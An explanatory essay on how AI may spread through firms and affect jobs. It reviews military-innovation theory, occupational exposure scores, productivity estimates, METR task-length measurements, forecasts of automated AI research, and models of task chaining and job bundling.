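The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed the best-known theory of why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others do not. In *The diffusion of military power*, he argues that adoption depends on how much each unit of the new system costs and how much an organization must change to use it. High unit costs favor rich states, while a need for deep organizational change favors smaller, more flexible forces, even if they have less money. According to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of the book that followed, the Soviet navy had the money and expertise to match American carriers but could not do it.

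Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, is cheap but can require an armed group to change a great deal. Horowitz used the groups' age to measure their rigidity. In an exchange published by H-Diplo, critics objected that size would have been a better measure. Flexibility is much harder to measure than money, so the organizational half of the theory is harder to test.

Most firms rent AI from the companies that build it, so starting costs little, but they may have to change a lot to use it well. Horowitz's theory implies that this combination favors small or new firms, while rich firms would have the advantage wherever a firm has to train its own large model. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI developed for the market might spread quickly among armies and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe disagree, because an army can buy a technology such as a generator without putting it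 to wide use.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction for the economy as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so the word does not mean that its effects will be small. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separates four stages:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
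2. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Early users try it out, for example by making simple apps for themselves.
4. People and organizations adapt what they do, which in this example could lead to software tailored to each user.

A model's test scores are evidence about the first stage, and Narayanan stresses how far a capable model can be from a useful product. The later stages take longer because people have to change their habits and rules. Buying more chips does not speed this up, according to a summary of the argument in the legal journal Jotwell. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can work out a technology's social effects from the technology alone. AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had expected did not happen.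 According to a critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organizations to stay in control, with a growing share of work consisting of controlling AI.

In *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto (2025) argues that AI is moving too fast for the comparison with electricity. By Robusto's estimate, electric motors took about 30 years to get from their main breakthrough to widespread adoption, and generative AI took about five. McKinsey surveys found that the share of businesses regularly using generative AI in at least one function rose from 33% in 2023 to over 70% by July 2024. Robusto concedes that the dates are open to dispute. The larger problem is that these figures measure use, which can spread very fast while reorganization stays slow. By the same standard, the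 Taftville mill would have counted as electrified once it had motors in the basement.

Robusto's other objection is stronger. A motor could do only what engineers had designed it to do, so electrification created jobs for electrical engineers that lasted for decades. Robusto argues that AI has plasticity, the ability to do more than it was designed to do, and could learn the new tasks that its arrival creates.

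Ding and Dafoe estimate that AI's main military effects could take until around the 2050s, if AI follows electricity's timetable starting from the advances of the early 2010s. They mention evidence that such delays have been getting shorter. The main effects on firms will probably come before the 2050s. Much of the delay in electrification was physical, since owners waited for buildings to wear out and utilities had to build power stations, and a firm can change its software without waiting for either. Contracts, licensing rules and managers' wish to keep their authority will still slow things down. The American navy's fifteen-year delay with radio was due more to its captains' wish to stay in command than to any shortage of equipment.

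### Five predictions for firms

If AI follows the pattern of electricity and the more successful military reorganizations, it should affect firms in five ways that researchers can check.

**If the military pattern carries over, large gains from AI should come late, after a firm has changed how it works.** A firm that merely adds AI to existing jobs should gain little at first, and much more once it redesigns those jobs. Large gains in the first year at firms that changed nothing else, with little more from a later redesign, would count against this prediction. A delay alone is weak evidence for it, since workers also need time to learn a tool in an unchanged job. The length of the delay is also a poor test, because it ran to decades in factories but to 14 months on the carrier Langley.

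**If the military pattern carries over, firms with the same AI should gain very different amounts.** Britain and the United States electrified their factories to a similar extent and flew similar naval aircraft, but got very different results. Well-run firms were more productive even before they had AI, so a performance gap between firms is not enough to support the prediction. Firms that have reorganized more should gain more from AI. The prediction fails if gains depend only on what kind of work a firm does or how much it spends on AI.

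**Gains within a firm should come in jumps.** Plants benefited from unit drive once they had new machines, a new layout and cheap power, and those with only one of these gained little. Some economic models of AI produce jumps for a similar reason. If a firm's output rose steadily in proportion to the number of tasks it gives to AI, that would be evidence against these models. An industry may still grow smoothly if its firms jump at different times, so national statistics are a weak test. American manufacturing as a whole surged in the 1920s partly because cheap power, high wages and money for investment reached most firms at about the same time.

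**New firms, departments and sites will probably reorganize around AI before old ones do.** Devine found that utilities had more success selling unit drive to companies that were building a plant than to those that already generated their own power. Germany similarly formed its panzer divisions while most of its army still marched on foot. The prediction is wrong if large, established firms convert their existing departments just as quickly and gain as much. They could, because they have the customers, the data and the capital. General Electric was an early adopter of group drive, but it also made the motors, so it had unusual reasons to adopt it quickly.

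**Reliance on AI should create new support jobs.** In 1942 Britain formed the Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers to maintain and repair army equipment, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 people, though many of them repaired vehicles. Firms that depend on AI should likewise need people to prepare its data, check its work and deal with its failures. A firm that ran most of its operations through AI and needed almost nobody for this work would be evidence against the prediction and for Robusto's idea of plasticity. Researchers would also have to count any people who do this work for the firm's suppliers, like the contractors' engineers who sat beside soldiers using Maven.

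## How forecasts based on task substitution work

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects start from the work people do now. Forecasters break it into tasks, judge which ones AI can do or speed up, and estimate how much money or labor that would save. Their forecasts range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to AI that can do all office work before 2028. Readers often take them all as predictions of job losses, though most of the forecasters predicted something narrower.

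### Scoring an occupation

To calculate an exposure score, researchers list an occupation's tasks, rate each one for how much AI could do or speed up, and add up the ratings, giving more weight to the more important tasks. In the United States they usually take the list from O\*NET, a Labor Department database of about 1,000 occupations and 19,000 tasks. The formula is:

E = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

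Each r is a task's rating between 0 and 1, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

A hypothetical claims assessor has ten tasks, each weighted by the time it takes. A task is rated 1 if a chatbot alone could halve that time without loss of quality, and 0.5 if the chatbot could do so only with extra software built around it.

| Task | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim and its documents | 0.15 | 1 |
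| Write the damage report | 0.15 | 1 |
| Write to customers | 0.10 | 1 |
| Look up repair prices | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Check photographs for fraud | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Calculate the payment | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Inspect the damage in person | 0.15 | 0 |
| Interview the customer | 0.10 | 0 |
| Negotiate with repair firms | 0.05 | 0 |
| Give evidence in disputes | 0.05 | 0 |

The first three tasks contribute 0.40 and the next three 0.125, so the score is 0.525. It would be 0.45 if every task had the same weight.

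Halving the time for the three tasks rated 1 would save 20% of an assessor's day, so eight assessors could handle the claims that ten handle now. With the extra software, the saving would be 32.5% and the insurer would need about seven, so a score of 0.525 does not mean that it could do without half of its assessors. Even these headcounts assume that the number of claims and the boundaries of the assessor's job stay the same.

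The most famous early scores rated whole occupations instead of tasks. In a 2013 study (published in a journal in 2017), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and on O\*NET's job descriptions, which covered three bottlenecks they thought would hold automation back: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. The model estimated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Roughly 47% of American jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70% (Broady, Dunson and Barr, *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, 2026).

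Frey and Osborne came closest to treating a machine that can do a worker's tasks as a replacement for the worker, because they asked whether machines could do whole jobs. But they wrote that they were estimating what was technically possible and did not try to predict how many jobs firms would actually automate. News coverage of their 47% estimate often left that out.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, introduced the task ratings used in the example above. In 2023 they had people and GPT-4 rate the O\*NET tasks by whether a language model could help a person do each one in half the time. They found that language models with a simple interface could speed up more than half of the tasks in only 1.8% of jobs. When they also counted software that developers had built or were likely to build, the share rose to the 46% that Tawil cites. Because the ratings measure time saved,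 a high score can describe a worker who is about to lose a job or one who is about to get much more done.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) bases its scores on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from 2024, recording what people used it for and which work activities it handled successfully. Some of the results are nearly the reverse of Frey and Osborne's. Writers and authors, whom Frey and Osborne gave a 3.8% probability of automation, have one of the highest scores, while roofers, whom they gave 90%, have one of the lowest.

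The scores also depend on who does the rating. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had AI models score about 19,000 tasks on features such as how much unwritten know-how they require. The results correlated at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and different reasoning models agreed with one another at above 0.8. Indexes from before ChatGPT hardly agree with newer ones, and two older indexes, built from patents and from AI test results, correlate at only 0.31.

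Two raters' scores can have a correlation above 0.8 and still produce very different forecasts, because correlation doesn't measure whether the scores are equally high. For example, one AI model might rate the assessor's three software-dependent tasks at 1 instead of 0.5, which would raise the occupation's score from 0.525 to 0.65. If it raised every occupation's score by a similar proportion, its scores would still correlate closely with the other rater's, but its estimate of how much of the economy AI could affect would be about a quarter higher.

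### From tasks to economic growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu used such scores to estimate the effect on the whole economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, relies on a result known as Hulten's theorem. If some of the tasks in an economy become cheaper, total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) rises by approximately:

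share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu filled in the two numbers as follows:

- **Share of tasks.** About 19.9% of American work, measured by wages, was exposed to AI. A study of computer vision suggested that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%.
- **Cost saving.** Studies of AI in writing and customer support suggested an average saving of 27% in labor costs. Labor is a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%.

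Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53% because the studies had measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and some later tasks would be harder.

Acemoglu's calculation forecasts productivity, not jobs. It does not assume that AI replaces people, because it counts a task as cheaper whether a machine takes it over or a worker does it faster. But it does assume that firms keep doing the same tasks, so it leaves out the savings from a redesign like Ford's, which eliminated invoices instead of processing them more cheaply.

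The same arithmetic, applied to the fuel that electric motors saved in the 1890s, would have predicted a gain of less than 1%, far below what manufacturers later reported from rearranged plants. But a forecast of a small gain for American manufacturing over the next ten years would have been about right, because the large gains came only in the 1920s. Acemoglu's estimate also covers only ten years.

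*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. It argues that productivity growth might double if AI let more scientific fields advance by using computing power, and that Acemoglu dismissed such possibilities too quickly. He set them aside because he thought they were unlikely to matter much within the decade. That judgment looked more reasonable in 2024 than it does now that AI speeds up research at the companies that build it.

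The inputs are also out of date. The cost savings come from studies of an early ChatGPT and an older customer-support assistant, neither of which could carry out long tasks by itself, and computer vision was a poor guide to how cheaply firms could use language models. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same formula with newer studies and a wider range of affected occupations, and projects that AI will raise productivity and output by 1.5% by 2035. Tripling both of Acemoglu's inputs would multiply the result by nine, to about 6%. The formula can therefore produce larger estimates, although Hulten's theorem becomes less accurate as the changes get larger.

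### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* breaks the method into three steps. Researchers first time human experts on a set of tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time gets longer. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50%. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form:

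p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls with task length. With h at 20 hours and b at 1, a model completes half of the 20-hour tasks, four-fifths of the 5-hour tasks and a third of the 40-hour tasks. So for a user who needs 80% reliability, the same model's horizon is 5 hours. The hours measure how long the work takes a person, and the model may finish much faster.

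Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In January, Cotra, also at METR, had a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March that looked far too low, because one model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, since METR had few very long tasks and had sometimes guessed how long they would take a person.

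METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon would become about 12 or 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

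A model's 27-hour horizon is measured on separate tasks with clear instructions, mostly in software, while a job also involves deciding what to work on. METR doesn't claim that such a model can replace someone for three working days. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who repost METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

METR's own results suggest that AI's gains on checkable tasks may not carry over to work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial advance on checkable tasks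 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees on tasks drawn from the group's real work.

### AI that replaces AI researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict when AI will take over the work of the companies that build it. One milestone in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* is an "automated coder", meaning AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

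To forecast when the automated coder would arrive, the group first had to choose a time horizon long enough to qualify. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were calling this step a huge weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to replacing the engineers, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and extend that trend. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and they estimate how long that gain takes to double. This bases the forecast less on separate test tasks and more on what happens inside a working organization.

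In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the six, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The six also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

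Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Under their fastest model in August, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4%. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3 the same conversion gives only about 1.2. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge how well it supports the estimate.

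Lifland and colleagues define the superhuman researcher milestone as the point when a company would rather have only AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. This definition avoids adding up tasks, and it doesn't imply that the company would dismiss its researchers, because people and AI together might still do better than AI alone.

Some methods for dating the milestone rely on counting tasks. Anthropic has published a graph of how many of its research and development tasks are at each level of automation, and extending the trend gives a date in late 2027. Here the forecasters treat completing the tasks as replacing the researchers, so the date will be too early if the list omits some of the work, such as noticing that a project is pointless. Extending engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028, while the group's full model, limited to runs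 that match the 1.7, gives February 2027. Unlike the simple extrapolations, the full model includes the speedup that automated research would give to further research.

Even AI that could do all the researchers' work might not speed up progress much, because experiments also need computer chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of this objection, since research has already roughly doubled in speed without being limited by chips. But Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow research later. Such a bottleneck, a remaining input or task that limits total output, can keep an organization's output from rising as AI does more tasks.

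A forecast for AI companies is also weak evidence about other employers. AI companies do most of their work on computers, build the AI themselves and can change their procedures without asking a regulator. These differences would matter less if AI could automate all white-collar work, since it could presumably help firms reorganize too. But predicting when AI will be able to do that work is different from predicting when an insurer or a hospital would use it that way.

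### What happened to the jobs with high scores

Broady and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities with changes in American employment from 2019 to 2024 for 70 of the 80 occupations that Tomlinson and colleagues had listed as the most or least suited to AI. On average, employment fell by 3% in the 36 high-risk occupations (those with a probability of at least 70%), fell by 6% in the 18 moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the 16 low-risk ones.

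The scores therefore pointed in the right direction, and some predictions were good. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% probability of automation, and their employment fell by 51%. Employment of switchboard operators fell by 47%. Other predictions were badly wrong. Operators of forklifts and similar vehicles had a 93% probability of automation, but their number grew by 28%, while the number of mathematicians, whose probability was under 5%, fell by 16%.

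The high-risk average also depends heavily on fashion and other models, whose employment grew by 131%. The averages count each occupation equally, regardless of size, and without models the high-risk group shrank by about 6%, the same as the moderate group. The low-risk group would still have grown by about 5% without prosthodontists, its fastest-growing occupation. So the scores separated low-risk jobs from the rest but did not separate moderate from high risk. Even in the low-risk group, half of the occupations lost jobs, compared with 58% in the high-risk group.

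In the 38 occupations where Copilot was most applicable, total employment rose by about 4%, from nearly 8.3 million to 8.62 million, while in the 35 where it was least applicable, employment fell by about 1%. The pandemic could explain much of the difference, because it came in the middle of this period and hit manual and in-person work hard. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and employment in the first group had already fallen slightly that year.

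Broady and colleagues conclude that exposure scores are better read as signs that an occupation will be restructured than as forecasts of job losses. They show that the scores predicted job losses poorly, but they measured employment and wages and did not examine whether the jobs had changed, so their data don't support the claim about restructuring.

More recent data on young workers support the scores more strongly. Tawil cites Stanford researchers who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16%, relative to other jobs, by late 2025, while older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. The gap for young workers has since widened. But a single score for each occupation would not have predicted this difference by age.

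The effect of AI on a job also depends on how exposure is spread across its tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) used résumés to find out what firms had built with AI between 2010 and 2023, mostly before generative AI, and compared it with the tasks of each occupation. An occupation with higher average exposure (by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations) lost about 14.5% of its share of the firm's jobs over five years. But if the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%, because workers could spend the time they saved on the rest. A chatbot that can do a little of everything a customer service agent does therefore threatens the job more than software that files the agent's expense reports perfectly. Firms that used AI also grew faster, which offset much of the loss. Altogether,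 exposure explained about a seventh of the differences in how occupations' shares of employment changed.

Exposure is only a rough guide even to whether people use AI. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which people in the most vulnerable jobs, such as bookkeeping, applied AI to three times as many relevant tasks as people in safer jobs, but still used only a fraction of its potential.

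*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap by comparing AI with the worker who would otherwise do the task. Suppose AI can produce a report for $40, including the cost of checking it. If an employee earns $200 a day and writes four reports, each costs $50, so the firm gains by using AI. If a colleague on the same pay writes eight, each costs $25, and the firm does better to leave the task to the colleague. Both workers have the same exposure, but AI has a comparative advantage over only the first. In a survey of German employees, an index based on this comparison accounts for almost 60% of the variation between occupations in AI use, against 14% for exposure alone. The two measures differ substantially for about 30% of workers.

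The 60% overstates how well the index would predict the future, because Lindenlaub and colleagues estimated the cost of using AI for each task partly from where people were already using it. Prices also change quickly, and a fall from $40 to $20 a report would make AI worthwhile for both employees. Like the exposure scores, the index covers only the tasks in today's jobs.

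## Why adding up tasks can give the wrong forecast

An exposure score is a sum, so each task adds the same amount regardless of what happens to the rest of the job. If AI takes over an assessor's letters to customers, the formula treats the inspections and negotiations as unchanged. Several economic models from 2026 drop this assumption. They allow for workers doing their other tasks better after handing one over, steps going to AI only because of the steps next to them, and firms dividing the work into different jobs.

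### When the qualities of tasks multiply

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) starts from an idea that Michael Kremer published in 1993. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because a seal called an O-ring failed, and Kremer modeled production in which one bad step likewise ruins the whole product. His model multiplies the qualities of the steps, so an excellent damage report is worth little if the insurer then pays the wrong customer.

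In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spreads those hours over the remaining tasks and does them better.

Suppose a job has ten tasks, the worker has ten hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. With one hour per task, every quality is 1 and so is their product, the job's output. A machine can do any of the tasks, but only at a quality of 0.5. If k tasks go to machines, output is:

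0.5ᵏ × (10/(10 − k))¹⁰⁻ᵏ

| Tasks done by machines | Hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The first machine directly cuts output in half, but the other nine tasks each get 1.11 hours instead of 1. The extra time multiplies output by about 2.58 (1.11 multiplied by itself nine times), which more than makes up for the loss. The firm gains from handing over three tasks, although the machine is worse than the worker at all of them. A forecaster who compared machine and worker task by task would have predicted no automation.

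Some machines are worth renting only in groups. Suppose their quality is 0.8 and renting each one costs 1.5 units of output. Output after rent is 1 with no machines, 0.56 with one, 0.81 with two, 1.72 with three and 2.99 with five. A firm that tried them on one task and then on two would conclude that the machines were not worth the rent. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may therefore adopt several tools at once, even if the machines improve smoothly.

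The example exaggerates these effects. Spending twice as long on all ten tasks would make the output 1,024 times as valuable, but an assessor who calculates a payment twice as carefully usually arrives at the same payment. If quality stopped rising after the first hour, the first machine would cut output in half. So the result depends on whether people use the time they save to do the rest of the job better. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans's essay for the think tank EIG, gives plausible cases, such as a lawyer who reviews fewer documents and thinks harder about strategy. Exposure scores don't include how long people spend on each task or how well they do it, and Gans wants researchers to measure both before and after a firm adopts AI.

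The number of jobs also depends on how much more customers buy. With three of the ten tasks automated, each worker in the example produces 52% more. Suppose prices fall in line with costs, wages stay the same, the machines are free and customers value better work as they would more work. Of 100 workers, the firm needs 66 if sales do not rise, 81 if they rise by about 0.5% for each 1% fall in price, and 152 if they rise by about 2%. A forecaster who only subtracted the automated tasks would have expected 70.

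Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. That is true in the example unless sales hardly respond to price, but it doesn't always hold. If the machines were as good as the worker, automating the same three tasks would raise output per worker twelvefold. If sales then rose 0.5% for each 1% fall in price, the firm would need only 29 workers.

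In May 2026 Amodei suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%. In the ten-task example, a worker who puts all ten hours into the one task left produces more than before only if the machines' quality is above 0.77. At a quality of 1, the worker produces ten times as much, and the firm needs a tenth as many people unless it can sell far more.

Jobs with few tasks have less protection from automation. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas supposes that automating a task costs a firm $10 million. The firm has much more reason to pay if that task is the last one a worker does, because automating it saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores but also advise, present and negotiate. A reader commented that this could make job losses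 very abrupt. Workers with many tasks would become more valuable as AI took over one task after another, until so few remained that the firm had a strong reason to automate the rest.

### One check for several steps

Demirer and colleagues model the time people spend checking AI's work. A person must check any step that AI does on its own. In an AI chain, AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last result. If that result is wrong, AI starts again.

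Suppose an assessor compares quotes from repair firms, copies the best one into a form and writes the damage report. By hand, these steps take 2 hours, 0.2 hours and 2 hours. AI succeeds at each step with a probability of 0.9, and giving it instructions and checking one attempt takes an hour. A single step done by AI therefore costs 1/0.9 hours on average, or about 1.11. If the insurer decides on each step separately, AI should do the two long ones and the assessor should fill in the form:

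1.11 + 0.2 + 1.11 = 2.42 hours

If AI does all three steps in a chain, it succeeds at the whole chain with a probability of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the assessor checks only the report:

1/0.9³ = 1.37 hours

AI now fills in the form, which the assessor could do in 12 minutes, because handing that step to the assessor would break the chain and require a second check. The chain would be cheaper even if AI filled in the form correctly only slightly more than half the time. Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example where AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time and the chain still costs less than half as much as the best way of handling the steps separately.

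The three steps take 4.2 hours by hand. Someone who judged them separately would expect AI to save 42% of that time, but the chain saves 67%. More reliable AI would widen the gap by letting each check cover more work. For a long series of identical steps that are slow to do by hand, it is fastest to check after every nine or ten steps if AI is 90% reliable, and after every 99 or 100 if it is 99% reliable. Checking takes about a tenth as much time per step at 99% reliability as at 90%.

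The order of the steps can decide whether a firm uses AI at all. In another of the paper's examples, two of a firm's four steps suit AI, so its exposure score would be 50% in any order. Together, the four steps take 28 hours by hand. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI, because handing over one suitable step and checking it takes slightly longer than doing it by hand. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, one check covers both and the total falls to about 24 hours.

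These results assume that a check finds every error and that AI's failures at different steps are independent. They also assume that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking one step, although Demirer and colleagues note that a little extra time per step would not change the logic. A more serious limit for the reorganization argument is that the model keeps the list of steps fixed, so it leaves out any savings from eliminating steps, which is what Ford did.

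### Thresholds and the productivity J-curve

A firm changes its arrangement of work only when another becomes cheaper, so steady progress in AI can bring uneven gains. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that take 14 hours by hand, the first much harder for AI than the second. On their scale of AI quality, which ends at 1, the firm uses no AI below 0.5. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does the easier step and a person checks it. Above that, AI does both steps in a chain.

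As quality rises from 0.5 to 0.92, the time required falls from 14 hours to about 10.3. Raising quality from 0.92 to 1 cuts it to 4. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend beyond 0.92 would expect the firm to save less than another hour, but it would save more than six.

Demirer and colleagues connect this pattern to the productivity J-curve, which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology first spends time and money on new procedures, training and software. Official statistics count the hours its employees spend on this but mostly do not count the results as output, so measured productivity dips. Later the new procedures help the firm produce more, and measured productivity climbs, tracing a J on a graph. The three economists estimated that, after allowing for this hidden investment in computer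 hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figures showed.

The chain model reproduces the J-curve's slow start and later climb, but not its dip. Firms in the model can rearrange their work for free, so better AI never raises their costs. The J-curve dips because firms pay for the change in advance. The two explanations imply different timing. If firms are waiting for AI to cross a threshold, a better model could bring the gains quickly. If they are paying for a redesign, the gains depend on how long the redesign takes, as they did when factories switched to electric motors. Small gains today fit both explanations, and would also fit a future in which large gains never come.

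*Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) adds another reason for delay, because doing one task can make a worker better at related tasks. An assessor who never reads claims may become worse at interviewing the customers who made them, and so may keep reading some even though AI could read them all. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore adds little or nothing to output. The larger gains come when the rest are automated and it becomes worthwhile to use AI fully.

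### Testing the chain model

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model on data about how people already use AI. They took ratings of which tasks AI could do from Eloundou and colleagues, and inferred which tasks AI was already doing from Anthropic's records of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so they had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks into a likely order. They also used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and order management, in which practitioners had listed 13,482 steps in order. They labelled each step by matching it to the most similar O\*NET task.

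The model predicts that the steps AI does will be next to each other, and in both datasets they were adjacent more often than chance would produce. But the average run was only 1.45 tasks long in the O\*NET occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes, so longer chains are still rare.

AI should also be more likely to do a step if it does the neighboring ones. Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that AI was about 5 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or after. That is a large difference, since AI does only 13% of all O\*NET tasks. Whether AI did the tasks two places away made no detectable difference.

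The third prediction, that AI does fewer of the steps it is suited to when those steps are scattered, is the most important for forecasts. It held in the business processes, where the arrangement of the steps mattered about as much as their number. In the occupations, scattering had no detectable effect. Demirer and colleagues think the effect appears where someone recorded the real order of the work and disappears where a language model had to guess it. That is plausible, but the claim still lacks support for occupations, the unit that most forecasts use. A review from June, *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), cited an earlier version of the paper to argue that scores which ignore the order of tasks "will systematically misread which jobs are at risk". The October results are too mixed to support such a firm conclusion.

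None of these tests establishes cause and effect. Someone who has a chatbot open for one task may use it for the next out of convenience. Anthropic's records also do not show whether people checked the steps in between, so the tests do not measure the reduction in checking that makes a chain worthwhile. Better evidence would come from experiments that change how firms arrange their work, such as the one Kim, Kim and Koning ran with startups in 2026.

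### What makes jobs split or widen

Firms can also change which tasks make up each job. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage reflects every skill the job requires, even when some of those skills are not in use. For example, a university pays a professor the full rate for time spent wiping the board. A firm can avoid this waste by giving each task to a specialist, but the specialists have to hand work over to one another and explain it.

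One of their examples has three tasks, which take 1, 2 and 2 hours and require skills worth 3, 1 and 2 units of pay an hour. Handing over the work takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second.

| Division of the tasks | Wage cost if hand-offs take no time | Wage cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, one task each | 9 | 18.5 |
| One worker for tasks 1 and 2, another for task 3 | 16 | 18 |
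| One worker for task 1, another for tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
| One worker for everything | 30 | 30 |

With hand-offs, it is cheapest for the firm to combine the first two tasks, because the first takes so long to hand over. AI could lead the firm to split these jobs up or combine them further. If AI cut the skill needed for the first task from 3 units to 1, using three separate workers would become cheapest, at a cost of 10.5 against 11 for the existing arrangement. If it instead reduced the third task to a check needing 0.2 units of skill and 0.2 hours, one worker would do everything, at a cost of 13.4 against 14.0. Demirer and colleagues therefore do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

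Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, gives more specific conditions for when automation splits a job and when it widens one. In the model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, and a worker who takes over someone else's work has to reconstruct what that person knew. Automation splits a job if the machine has a standard interface, which roughly means that anyone can use it without knowing the case. For example, an insurer whose software turned photographs into damage estimates in a fixed format could divide the rest of the assessor's work between two people. If running the software requires the assessor's knowledge of the claim, the assessor's job tends to widen. Gans shows this only for jobs in the middle of the range of expertise, and only while the number of different jobs stays the same.

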